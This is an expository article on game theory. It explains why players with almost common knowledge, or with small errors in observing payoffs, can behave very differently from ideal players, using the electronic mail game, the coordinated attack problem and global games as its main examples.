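# Common knowledge and almost common knowledge: why ideally rational agents can behave differently from nearly ideal ones

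## Games, knowledge and what it means to be nearly ideal

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. Its standard models describe ideal players. An ideal player does whatever serves her goals best given what she expects of the others, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and knows the rules and the stakes. She also knows that the others know all this, that they know she knows it, and so on without end. No real person fully meets this ideal, and in some games players who miss it by an arbitrarily small amount act quite differently from players who meet it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists who use the models usually hope that a small departure from the ideal makes only a small difference to what people do.

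### A small coordination game

Ann and Bob each choose between two actions, A and B, at the same time and without talking. Choosing A is like staying out of a joint venture, and choosing B is like putting money into it. If both choose B, each gains 1. Someone who chooses A gets 0 whatever the other does, and someone who chooses B alone loses 2. The table lists Ann's result first.

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
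|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Ann chooses B | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are payoffs, which measure how much each player wants each outcome, taking into account everything she cares about. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) uses the same payoffs for two generals deciding whether to attack a weak enemy.

Ann's choice should depend on the probability, q, that she assigns to Bob choosing B. Choosing B gives her 1 if Bob also chooses it and −2 otherwise, so on average she gets q − 2(1 − q), which is 3q − 2. Choosing A gives her 0. Her best reply, the game theorists' term for the action that does best given what she expects of Bob, is therefore B if q is above 2/3 and A if it is below. The threshold rises with the loss she takes if she chooses B and Bob doesn't. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, call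 this loss M, which makes the threshold M/(M + 1). With a loss of 99, Ann would need to be more than 99% sure that Bob will choose B.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking B with probability 2/3. The definition doesn't determine which one the players will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells Thomas Schelling's example of this difficulty, in which a couple lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, the couple have four equilibria of the simple kind, without random choice, one for each floor where they might both look.

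Rationalizability is a more permissive notion. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are never a best reply. Both actions survive in the A/B game, since A is the best reply to A and B is the best reply to B. So Ann may choose B because she expects Bob to choose B, while Bob chooses A because he expects Ann to choose A. Each has a good reason for the choice, but Ann loses 2.

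If we change Ann's payoffs so that she loses 2 by playing B whatever Bob does, B is never her best reply, and the first round of removal eliminates it. Bob's payoffs are unchanged, but he no longer has any reason to expect Ann to play B, so the second round removes his B too. Unlike the first round, the second requires Bob to know Ann's payoffs and believe that she is rational. In a game with more rounds of removal, the third would require Ann to believe this about Bob, and so on. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, credit B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce with the general result, from 1984, that players whose rationality is common knowledge choose actions that survive every round. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) contains a proof that the match between rationalizability and common belief in rationality also holds in games with infinitely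 many actions, provided that payoffs vary continuously and the sets of actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either. At q = 1/2, B yields −1/2 on average and A yields 0, so A is risk-dominant. Both players would still prefer that they both play B, but this takes a good deal of mutual confidence, so their choices are sensitive to small doubts.

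### Knowing what others know

Ann will choose B only if she is confident that Bob will, and Bob is in the same position. Her choice therefore depends on what she thinks he thinks, and on what she thinks he thinks she thinks. Beliefs about what others believe are called higher-order beliefs. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, uses a simple example to show that they matter. Telling a friend something often changes the teller's own behaviour, even though the teller has learned nothing about the outside world. This would never happen if people acted only on what they knew of the outside world.

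The usual formal treatment starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be. A person knows a fact if it is true in every world that she cannot rule out. $K^1(E)$ denotes the situation in which everyone knows the fact E, called mutual knowledge of order 1. Mutual knowledge of order n is then $K^n(E) = K^1(K^{n-1}(E))$, which means that everyone knows that the fact is mutual knowledge of order n − 1. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order.

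The difference between everyone knowing a fact and the fact being common knowledge is easy to miss in daily life. Suppose every student in a class knows the instructor will be late, but each thinks she may be the only one who knows. Then a student says it aloud. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but the fact is now common knowledge.

A puzzle about a picnic shows what such an announcement can do. Some of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly, waiting for the messy diners to wipe. Suppose that exactly two are messy, Ann and Bob. Both already knew that somebody was messy, since each could see the other. But Ann could not rule out that her own face was clean, in which case Bob would have seen only clean faces. So she did not know that Bob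 knew until the cook made the announcement. When Bob fails to wipe at the first ring, she infers that he sees a messy face, which can only be hers. Bob reasons in the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

If k diners are messy, they all wipe their faces at the kth ring after the cook announces that somebody is messy. Before the announcement, "somebody is messy" is mutual knowledge of order k − 1 and no higher. With a hundred messy diners, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through 99 levels, yet without the announcement nobody would wipe, however many times the cook rang. The announcement adds the hundredth level and every level above it.

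People can have reason to believe all of the infinitely many levels of common knowledge without working through any of them. David Lewis, the philosopher who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, explained how a public event can provide a finite basis for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account in detail. If everyone who notices the event can also see that everyone notices it, and all of them draw the same conclusions from it, then each further level follows from the one below. Fallible evidence is a more serious worry than the number of levels. Morris and Shin point out that beliefs about the world usually rest on good but fallible sources, and strict common knowledge may be impossible to reach where messages can get lost. People often have mutual knowledge of a high but finite order instead, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein called "almost common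 knowledge".

Game theorists describe all these layers using a type, which is a full description of a player's beliefs about the game and about the other players' beliefs, at every order. Suppose the joint venture may be sound, in which case the payoffs are those in the table, or a fraud, in which case anyone who puts money in loses 2 whatever the other player does. Ann has read the accounts and knows which it is. Bob has not, and gives probability 0.9 to its being sound. All of this is common knowledge between them, apart from what the accounts showed. Ann then has two possible types, one that knows the venture is sound and one that knows it is a fraud. Bob has a single type, which gives Ann's types probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Every higher-order belief follows from these types and probabilities. For example, Bob is 90% confident that Ann is certain the venture is sound, and Ann is certain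 that he is 90% confident of this.

If Bob expects Ann to put money in whenever the venture is sound, B gives him 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so he can join her, and both can still choose B when the venture is sound. If his confidence that the venture is sound falls to 0.6, B gives him 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and he stays out however much he trusts Ann. Ann then stays out too, even though she knows the venture is sound, because she believes Bob is not confident enough to join.

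### When the limit misleads

Lowering Bob's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 is a large change, so its effect is unsurprising. It is puzzling when the departure from the ideal shrinks towards zero but its effect does not. Geometry has a simple example.

A staircase of n equal steps from one corner of a unit square to the opposite corner has length 2 for every n, because its horizontal pieces add up to 1 and so do its vertical pieces. As n grows, the gap between the staircase and the diagonal shrinks to zero, but the diagonal has length √2, about 1.41. A path between the same corners with a single bend halfway, at a distance h from the diagonal, has length 2√(1/2 + h²), which falls to √2 as h shrinks to zero. The diagonal's length is therefore a good approximation to the length of a slightly bent path, but not to the length of a staircase, even one with a billion steps. This is because length depends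 on direction, and the staircase gets closer to the diagonal in position but not in direction.

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) distinguishes the limit of a series of properties from the property of the limiting system. Every staircase in the series has length 2, so the limit of the lengths is 2, but the limiting system is a line of length √2. When the limit and the limiting system's property agree, we can study the limiting system in place of the real ones, but when they differ, it may be the wrong thing to study even though it is well defined.

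In games, the series consists of players who come closer and closer to the ideal, the property is their behaviour, and the limiting system is the ideal case. There is a discontinuity at the limit when the behaviour of ideal players differs from the behaviour that the series approaches. Since a game may allow several rationalizable actions, the comparison is often between sets of actions. For example, there is a discontinuity if ideal players may choose A or B, but players who fall short of the ideal, however slightly, may choose only A.

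If rationalizability excludes an action in the ideal case, it also excludes that action in all cases near enough, at least when the imperfection is a small error in describing players' beliefs about payoffs. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020) prove this in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*. But an action that looks reasonable for ideal players may be excluded for everyone near them.

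### Ways of falling short

Agents may fall short in their shared knowledge of the payoffs. Bob's 10% doubt about the venture was a shortfall of this kind, and it left B available. Yet a seemingly much smaller shortfall can rule out B altogether. In Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players' computers confirm each other's messages until one gets lost, and mutual knowledge may reach any finite order without having the effect of common knowledge. The form of the doubt can therefore matter more than its apparent size. There is also no single obvious way to measure closeness to common knowledge. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) replaces "knows" with "believes with probability p" in the standard definitions, and finds that definitions that were equivalent for knowledge are no longer equivalent. One of the resulting notions is common p-belief.

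Players may also fall short of the ideal by doubting one another's rationality. Suppose the payoffs are common knowledge, but Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob is not rational and might do anything. If she expects a rational Bob to choose B, then q is at least 0.95 and B is worth at least 0.85 to her. In the plain A/B game, B remains a best reply for her as long as she expects this of a rational Bob and her doubt about his rationality is below one third. The effect is harder to guess when players have doubts about both rationality and payoffs. Germano and colleagues find that the discontinuity in games like Rubinstein's survives if confidence in rationality stays high enough at every order. If that confidence fades to zero as the orders rise, the discontinuity vanishes and players can again choose B.

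Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "she thinks that I think" that a player carries out. The standard account of knowledge sets no limit on this depth, since it assumes that someone who knows a fact automatically knows everything that follows from it. The level-k model drops this assumption. A level-0 player acts by some simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats equilibrium as the limit of infinite depth in this model. In the A/B game, however, the level-0 rule determines what every higher level chooses. If level-0 players choose B with probability 0.7, every higher level chooses B, but if that probability is 0.6, every higher level chooses A.

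An observer who sees Ann choose B therefore cannot tell how deeply she reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that many standard games have the same problem. The paper addresses it with games in which players who reason to different depths choose different actions, and uses these games to test four language models for up to ten steps of reasoning.

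Strzalecki shows that shallow reasoning can make coordination easier. If players in the electronic mail game reason only to a limited depth, and their beliefs about one another's depth meet a fairly mild condition, then there is a finite number of messages after which all of them can choose the cooperative action, however high their individual limits. Their limited reasoning offsets their lack of common knowledge of the payoffs, so they behave more like ideal players with that common knowledge than players who reason without limit do.

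Players can be nearly ideal in different ways, and a conclusion that holds for one departure from the ideal may fail for another. Knowing what ideal players would do is therefore not enough to predict what real players will do. We also need to know which imperfections the real players have, and whether behaviour approaches the ideal as those imperfections shrink.

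## Coordinated attack and the electronic mail game

A channel that occasionally loses messages is a small imperfection that we can describe exactly. About ten years before Rubinstein's paper, computer scientists used a story about two generals to ask whether two parties could coordinate their actions over such a channel.

### Two generals and one messenger

Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the problem to Jim Gray. They ask how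 long the generals will take to coordinate an attack if the messenger happens to get through every time that night.

The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. Suppose the northern general proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives. He doesn't know that it arrived, and without it the southern general would stay put, so he waits for an acknowledgement. The southern general sends one, and it arrives too. But the southern general doesn't know that it arrived, and he realises that his colleague won't move without it, so he waits for an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so a further level is always missing. After the first delivery, the southern general knows of the plan. After the second, the northern general knows that the southern general knows of it.

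No plan for exchanging messages can produce a joint attack without the risk that one general attacks alone. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack once k + 1 messages have arrived, and never lets one general attack alone. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it does not arrive, since otherwise the sender would be attacking alone. So the last message is unnecessary, and k messages are enough. The same reasoning applies to the kth message and to each one before it, so the plan would have to work with no messages at all. That is impossible, because a general who has not heard of the attack cannot join it.

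In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) present the result as two theorems about generals who follow a fixed plan and would not attack without any communication. First, under a correct plan, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, if messages can always fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without any communication. So under a correct plan, the generals never attack.

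Even perfectly reliable delivery may not be enough for common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues imagine that Alice's messages always reach Bob, but after an unpredictable delay, up to some small limit. If her message doesn't include the time she sent it, she must wait the full limit before she knows that Bob has it. Each further round of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another wait of the same length, so they never reach common knowledge, even if the limit is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and Alice writes the time on the message, then once the limit has passed, it is common knowledge that she sent it.

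The generals refuse any risk of attacking alone, so for them a messenger who fails once in a billion trips is no better than one who fails every other time. This makes some sense in computing because, as Halpern explains in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, it is often hard to put a probability on failure in the situations that the story represents. But Ann and Bob were willing to take a risk in the A/B game, where Ann was happy to choose B if she was more than two-thirds sure that Bob would. Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows that even players like these may fail to coordinate after a message or two.

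### Rubinstein's game

In the joint venture example, only Ann knows whether the venture is sound or a fraud, and the two are now equally likely. As before, a player who chooses B gets 1 if the venture is sound and the other player also chooses B, and loses 2 otherwise. A player who chooses A always gets 0.

Ann's computer sends Bob's computer a message if and only if the venture is sound. Bob's computer automatically confirms receipt, Ann's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small, independent probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer sent, and chooses A or B. These rules are common knowledge between the players.

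With ε = 1/10, the possible situations begin as follows.

| Venture | Messages Ann's computer sent | Messages Bob's computer sent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Sound | 2 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| Sound | 2 | 2 | 0.03645 |

The list is infinite, and from the second row onwards each row is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the game with such a list and the rows that each player cannot tell apart. Ann sees only her own count, so she cannot tell the second row from the third, or the fourth from the fifth. Bob cannot tell the first from the second, or the third from the fourth. If the venture is sound, nine messages arrive on average, and the number that arrive is the order to which its soundness is mutual knowledge.

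Ann's choice is easy if her computer sent nothing, because she knows that the venture is a fraud. She chooses A.

If Bob's computer sent nothing, he is in the first row or the second. The first is ten times as likely, so he assigns probability 10/11 to a fraud and 1/11 to a sound venture with a lost message. If he chooses B, he loses 2 if the venture is a fraud and gains at most 1 if it is sound. His expected payoff from B is at most −20/11 + 1/11 = −19/11, so he chooses A.

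Now suppose Ann's computer sent one message and received no confirmation. She knows that the venture is sound. Either her message got lost, with probability 10/19, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost, with probability 9/19. If her message got lost, Bob's computer sent nothing, and he chooses A, as we have just seen. B then gives her −2. In the other case it gives her at most 1. Her expected payoff from B is therefore at most −20/19 + 9/19 = −11/19, so she chooses A too.

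Bob is in no better position if his computer sent one message. He knows that the venture is sound and that Ann knows it. But he has had no reply to his confirmation, and the odds are again 10 to 9 that the confirmation got lost rather than the reply. If the confirmation got lost, Ann's computer sent only one message, and she chooses A. B is again worth at most −11/19 to him.

Every later step works in the same way. A player whose last message went unanswered must compare the chance ε that it got lost with the chance (1 − ε)ε that it arrived and the answer got lost. The probability that it got lost is therefore

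$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is always more than one half. If it did get lost, the other player has a count at which the earlier steps have already established A. So B is worth at most

$$-2\cdot\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}=-\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

This is negative for every possible ε, so both players choose A after any finite number of messages.

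Ann and Bob still stay out if their computers are more reliable. If the computers lose one message in a million, about a million messages arrive on average when the venture is sound, and its soundness is mutual knowledge to about the millionth order. Even then the choice is not close, because the upper limit on the value of B approaches −1/2 rather than 0 as ε shrinks. If no message could get lost, the exchange would never end, the venture's soundness would be common knowledge, and choosing B together would be an equilibrium. Players can therefore choose either action with common knowledge but only A with almost common knowledge, which is a discontinuity at the limit.

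Rubinstein's payoffs differ slightly from these. In his version the players gain by choosing A together in one state and B together in the other, so A is not automatically best in the first state. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, point out that this leaves a second equilibrium, in which both players always choose B. They remove it by making the players lose if they choose B together in the first state, as they do here when the venture is a fraud. The exact numbers matter little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* has the same induction with a gain of 2, a loss of 4 and a 51% chance of the bad state.

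With the fraud payoffs, A is also the only rationalizable action after any finite number of messages, but showing this can take many rounds of elimination. The first round eliminates B for Bob when his computer sent nothing, the second eliminates it for Ann after one message, the third for Bob after one message, and so on. Ruling out B for Ann after ten messages takes twenty rounds, and each new round requires another layer of belief in the players' rationality.

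Many readers find it hard to accept the conclusion as an account of sensible behaviour. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages had not been enough. He notes that many people in experiments act after a few messages. To solve the paradox, he proposes giving up the assumption that the players have common belief in one another's rationality.

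### Why confirmations do the damage

Lack of common knowledge does not by itself explain why Ann and Bob fail. Suppose that Ann's computer sends one message when the venture is sound, and Bob's computer never replies. Ann then never learns whether Bob received it. They still cannot reach common knowledge, and their mutual knowledge never gets beyond order 1.

But Ann and Bob can now choose B in equilibrium. Suppose Ann chooses B whenever the venture is sound, and Bob chooses B whenever he gets her message. If he gets it, he knows that the venture is sound and that Ann is choosing B, so B is his best reply. If he doesn't, a fraud is much more likely, so he chooses A. Ann's message arrives with probability 1 − ε, so her expected payoff from B is (1 − ε) − 2ε = 1 − 3ε. This is positive when ε is below 1/3, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. With ε = 1/10, a sound venture brings Ann 0.7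 on average and Bob 0.9. It is still an equilibrium for both to always choose A.

Ann's choice does not conflict with the theorem about the generals, because they insisted on never attacking alone, whereas she chooses B alone in one case out of ten and finds the risk worth taking.

Automatic confirmations destroy this equilibrium. Without them, Ann is 90% sure that Bob has her message. With them, she receives a confirmation in 81% of cases, and is then certain that he has it. In the remaining 19% she receives nothing, and her confidence falls to 9/19, or about 47%. Her confidence still averages 90% across the two cases, but she must be at least two-thirds sure to choose B, so she doesn't choose it when she receives no confirmation.

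Bob has to allow for this. In almost half of the cases in which Ann receives no confirmation, he did get her message. So when his own confirmation goes unanswered, he thinks it more likely than not that Ann has heard nothing and will stay out, and he stays out as well. Ann must then worry about whether her second message arrived, and the same doubt arises with every later message. Both players would gain if Ann could commit in advance to ignoring her screen. But once she sees no confirmation, she expects to do worse by playing B than by staying out, and Bob knows this.

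The size of the loss also matters. Suppose the loss is only 1/2, both from choosing B alone and from a fraud. If Bob chooses B whenever he gets a message, then B is worth 9/19 − 5/19 = 4/19 to Ann even when she receives no confirmation. She can choose B whenever the venture is sound, and Bob can choose it whenever he hears from her. When ε is small, the sender of an unanswered message thinks it slightly less likely than not that the message arrived. The induction therefore leads to the risk-dominant action, the one that is best when the other player is about equally likely to choose either action. Liang therefore assumes that the loss from choosing B alone is larger than the gain from choosing it together.

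### A limit on the number of messages

The players can also coordinate again if the computers keep their automatic confirmations but stop after N messages. Suppose each player chooses B if every message he or she could have received has arrived, and A otherwise. The player who receives the Nth message knows that the other is choosing B. The player who sent it would get no reply even if it arrived, so he or she still assigns probability 1 − ε to its arrival. The expected payoff from B is then 1 − 3ε, as in the game with one message. These strategies form an equilibrium whenever ε is below 1/3.

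Rubinstein had noted that a technical limit on the number of messages can restore further equilibria. In *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, De Jaegher (2007) finds that in the equilibrium with B, each player chooses B only after receiving every message they could receive. Rubinstein's induction rules out any weaker requirement because it still applies to every message that could have been answered. The players would do best with a very low limit. The results below are for ε = 1/10 and a sound venture.

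| Limit N | Probability that both choose B | Ann's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Bob prefers a single message because he then never chooses B alone. Ann prefers two messages because Bob, rather than Ann, then risks choosing B alone. Both would do better with one of these two exchanges than with any longer one.

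The probability that both players choose B is (1 − ε)^N, which helps explain the discontinuity. If we hold N fixed and make the computers more reliable, this probability approaches 1, so the players behave more and more like players with common knowledge who choose B. If we hold ε fixed and raise N, it approaches 0, and in the unlimited game it is 0 however small ε is. A system with very reliable messages and no limit on their number is therefore close to the ideal in one respect, but its players act very differently from those in an equally reliable system that stops after two messages.

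### Messages that players choose to send

In all these versions computers control when replies are sent, but people usually decide for themselves whether to reply, and replying takes at least a little effort. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, study a version in which messages are voluntary and reduce the sender's payoff, and find several equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages. In another, the informed player sends a single message when B is worthwhile, and the two coordinate on B whenever it arrives. The lack of a reply doesn't prevent this, because neither player expects one.

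There are also equilibria with longer exchanges. Binmore and Samuelson test all the equilibria for evolutionary stability. Roughly, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that follows it would resist a few newcomers who do something else. All the equilibria pass, including those with long exchanges, except the one in which the players ignore messages.

De Jaegher uses a slightly modified version of this game, in which attending to messages also lowers a player's payoff, to explain how players can get stuck with a long exchange even though both would be better off with one or two messages. If Bob will choose B only after several messages, Ann wants to know that they arrived before she commits herself, so she waits for his confirmations, and her waiting in turn justifies his caution.

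De Jaegher then drops the earlier versions' assumption that every confirmation proves the previous message arrived. People often answer "OK" to something they did not hear, so he lets players send false acknowledgements. Most of the long exchanges then turn out to depend on an empty threat. Suppose Ann catches Bob confirming a message she never sent. To deter him, she must choose A and still reply as though nothing were wrong, because silence would warn him to choose A too and escape the loss. But replying lowers her payoff, and once she has decided on A she gains nothing by it. When players make only threats they would have reason to carry out, exchanges of more than four messages are ruled out.

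A further argument eliminates equilibria with three or four messages. If Bob receives an unexpected message, he should infer that Ann is trying to coordinate and choose B, because sending it lowers her payoff and she would have no reason to do so if she meant to stay out. But if players respond to false acknowledgements in this way, there is no point in requiring genuine ones. Only the equilibria with one or two messages survive, and these are also the efficient ones.

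These results show that good equilibria exist when messages are voluntary, but not that players must reach one. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, concludes that Rubinstein's result may hold even when players decide strategically whether to communicate. He concludes more firmly that it holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

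### More players and other sources of news

Results for larger groups vary. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) contains a version of coordinated attack in which a continuum of players choose between attacking a risky spot and a safe one. If everyone who received no signal attacks the safe spot, everyone else does too in equilibrium. But in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, De Jaegher (2015) finds that additional confirmations can be useful in a larger group, although they only lower the chance of joint action when there are two players.

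It makes no difference which player learns the news first. Grafenhofer and Kuhle let chance decide whether Ann or Bob finds out, without telling either of them who sent the first message, and the players still always choose A. A direct glimpse of what the other player has received does matter. In the story of the generals, one general might see the messenger safely cross the first part of the valley, or see somebody enter the other camp.

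To model such a glimpse, Grafenhofer and Kuhle give each player a signal of the other's message count, which is usually correct and occasionally one too high. If the signal is accurate enough, there are again equilibria in which the players choose B. Suppose that Ann chooses B once her count reaches some number, and that Bob chooses B mainly based on his signal of her count. When Ann's count is high enough, she is sure that Bob's signal is high enough too, because it never understates her count. Bob's only worry is that his signal may be one too high, and he can accept that risk if it is small. Since Ann has no doubt about what Bob will do, his doubt does not spread to her and up the chain. Always choosing A remains an equilibrium.

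Dimitri (2003), in *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"*, gets the same effect with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, so neither depends on the other for the news. Suppose the mediator sends Ann and Bob one message each when the venture is sound, and each message gets lost with probability 1/10. If both players choose B when they receive a message, a player who has received one is 90% sure that the other will choose B, and the expected payoff from B is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A player who has received nothing thinks the venture is probably a fraud and chooses A.

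Even when both messages arrive, neither player knows that the other has received one, so the venture's soundness is only first-order mutual knowledge. Yet one message each from the mediator is enough to let Ann and Bob choose B, which even a million automatic confirmations cannot do. Dimitri concludes that efficient coordination depends less on how many levels of knowledge the players have than on how they communicate and whether the channel is reliable enough for the payoffs at stake.

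## Small errors in observing the payoffs

The trouble in the electronic mail game comes from an unusual arrangement in which two computers keep answering each other for as long as their messages arrive. Small errors in observing the payoffs are more common and have a similar effect. For example, two people considering the same investment usually form slightly different estimates of its worth, and neither sees the other's estimate. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson introduced the term "global game" for situations where chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes the draw with some error. They proved that when two players have two actions each, vanishingly small errors force them to follow risk dominance.

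### The investment game

Their best-known example is a variant of the A/B game. Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0, while one who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not.

| | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

At θ = 1/3, these are the payoffs of the A/B game divided by three. If Ann thinks Bob will invest with probability q, investing gives her θ − (1 − q) on average, so she should invest if q is above 1 − θ.

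Suppose first that θ is common knowledge. If θ is above 1, investing is dominant, meaning it is better than staying out whatever the other player does. If θ is below 0, staying out is dominant. If θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest, and also for both to stay out. At θ = 0.4, for example, each player gains 0.4 if both invest, and a player who invests alone loses 0.6. Investing is risk-dominant if θ is above 1/2, and staying out is risk-dominant if it is below.

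Now suppose neither player sees θ. Ann sees a private signal equal to θ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Bob sees a private signal with an independent error of the same kind. Before the signals arrive, every value of θ over a very wide range is equally likely, and all of this is common knowledge. Ann's best estimate of θ is then her own signal. She also thinks Bob's signal is as likely to be above hers as below it, and that the gap between them has standard deviation σ√2.

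Suppose σ = 0.1. In the first round of elimination, a player with a signal below 0 stays out, because she expects investing to lose money even if the other player invests. A player with a signal above 1 invests, because she expects investing to make money even if the other player stays out.

In the second round, suppose Ann's signal is 0.05. She would like to invest if she could count on Bob. But there is a 36% chance that his signal is below 0, in which case he stays out. Investing therefore gives her at most 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, and she stays out too. At a signal of 0.148 the best she can hope for is exactly 0, so the second round removes investing at every signal below that. In general, if the other player certainly stays out below k, the next round raises the boundary to the signal x that solves

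$$x=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The right-hand side is the chance that the other player's signal is below k. The same reasoning works downwards from 1.

| Round | Players stay out at signals below | Players invest at signals above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
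| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The boundaries meet at 1/2. A player whose signal is exactly on the lower boundary thinks there is an even chance that the other player's signal is lower than hers, in which case he stays out, so her expected payoff from investing is at most her signal minus 1/2. If the boundary is below 1/2, she expects a loss from investing, and so does a player with a slightly higher signal. Investing at those signals is therefore eliminated too, and the boundary rises until it reaches 1/2. Similar reasoning lowers the upper boundary to 1/2. The only strategy left is to invest at signals above 1/2 and stay out at signals below it.

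This argument about the boundary does not depend on σ, so the cutoff is 1/2 however accurate the signals are. Accuracy affects only the number of rounds. With σ = 0.1, the seventh round rules out investing at a signal of 0.4. With σ = 0.01, each step is shorter, so reaching the same conclusion takes more than forty rounds.

If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, Ann and Bob can both invest and gain 0.4 each. With small errors in observing θ, each invests only if their own signal is above 0.5. For each player, the chance of such a signal is 16% when σ is 0.1, 2% when σ is 0.05, and less than one in a billion trillion when σ is 0.01. There is a discontinuity at the limit, because the probability that they both invest approaches 0 as the errors shrink, yet both investing is an equilibrium when there are no errors.

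The errors don't always hurt the players. At θ = 0.6, the errors remove the worse equilibrium, in which both stay out. Levin (2006) points out in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* that investing together is efficient whenever θ is above 0, so in the limit of small errors the players lose out only when θ lies between 0 and 1/2.

### Confidence that runs out

The possibility of a negative θ affects even players who are practically certain that θ is close to 0.4. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, calculate how far this confidence extends. Suppose both signals are 0.4 and σ is 0.006. Each player is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this confident, and so on for ten levels. Each further level requires a signal about 0.02 higher, and 0.4 is too low for the eleventh. More accurate signals add levels, but never all the levels needed for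 common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, investing would be a reasonable choice for both.

Players can follow the cutoff strategy without this reasoning. Ann only has to assume that Bob is equally likely to invest or stay out and choose her best reply. Morris and Shin stress that this rule of thumb also works in a large group. In their version with a continuum of investors, someone who invests gets θ − 1 plus the proportion of the others who invest. A player whose signal is at the cutoff thinks every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average is one half, so the cutoff is again 1/2. People who reason very little may therefore behave as the theory predicts for players who reason without limit, which matters for interpreting experiments with such games.

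### Public and private signals

So far each player has had only private information. Suppose that Ann and Bob also read a published estimate of θ, called y, whose error has standard deviation τ. Each combines it with a private signal, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. Morris and Shin define

$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}$$

and prove that only one strategy survives elimination if γ is at most 2π. If γ is larger, there are several equilibria for some values of y.

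γ falls as the private signals become more accurate and rises as the public one does. Since τ appears to the fourth power, the public signal doesn't have to be especially accurate to restore multiple equilibria. With σ = 0.1, τ only has to fall below about 0.17. With σ = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.05, so a published estimate can restore multiple equilibria even if its typical error is five times that of a private signal.

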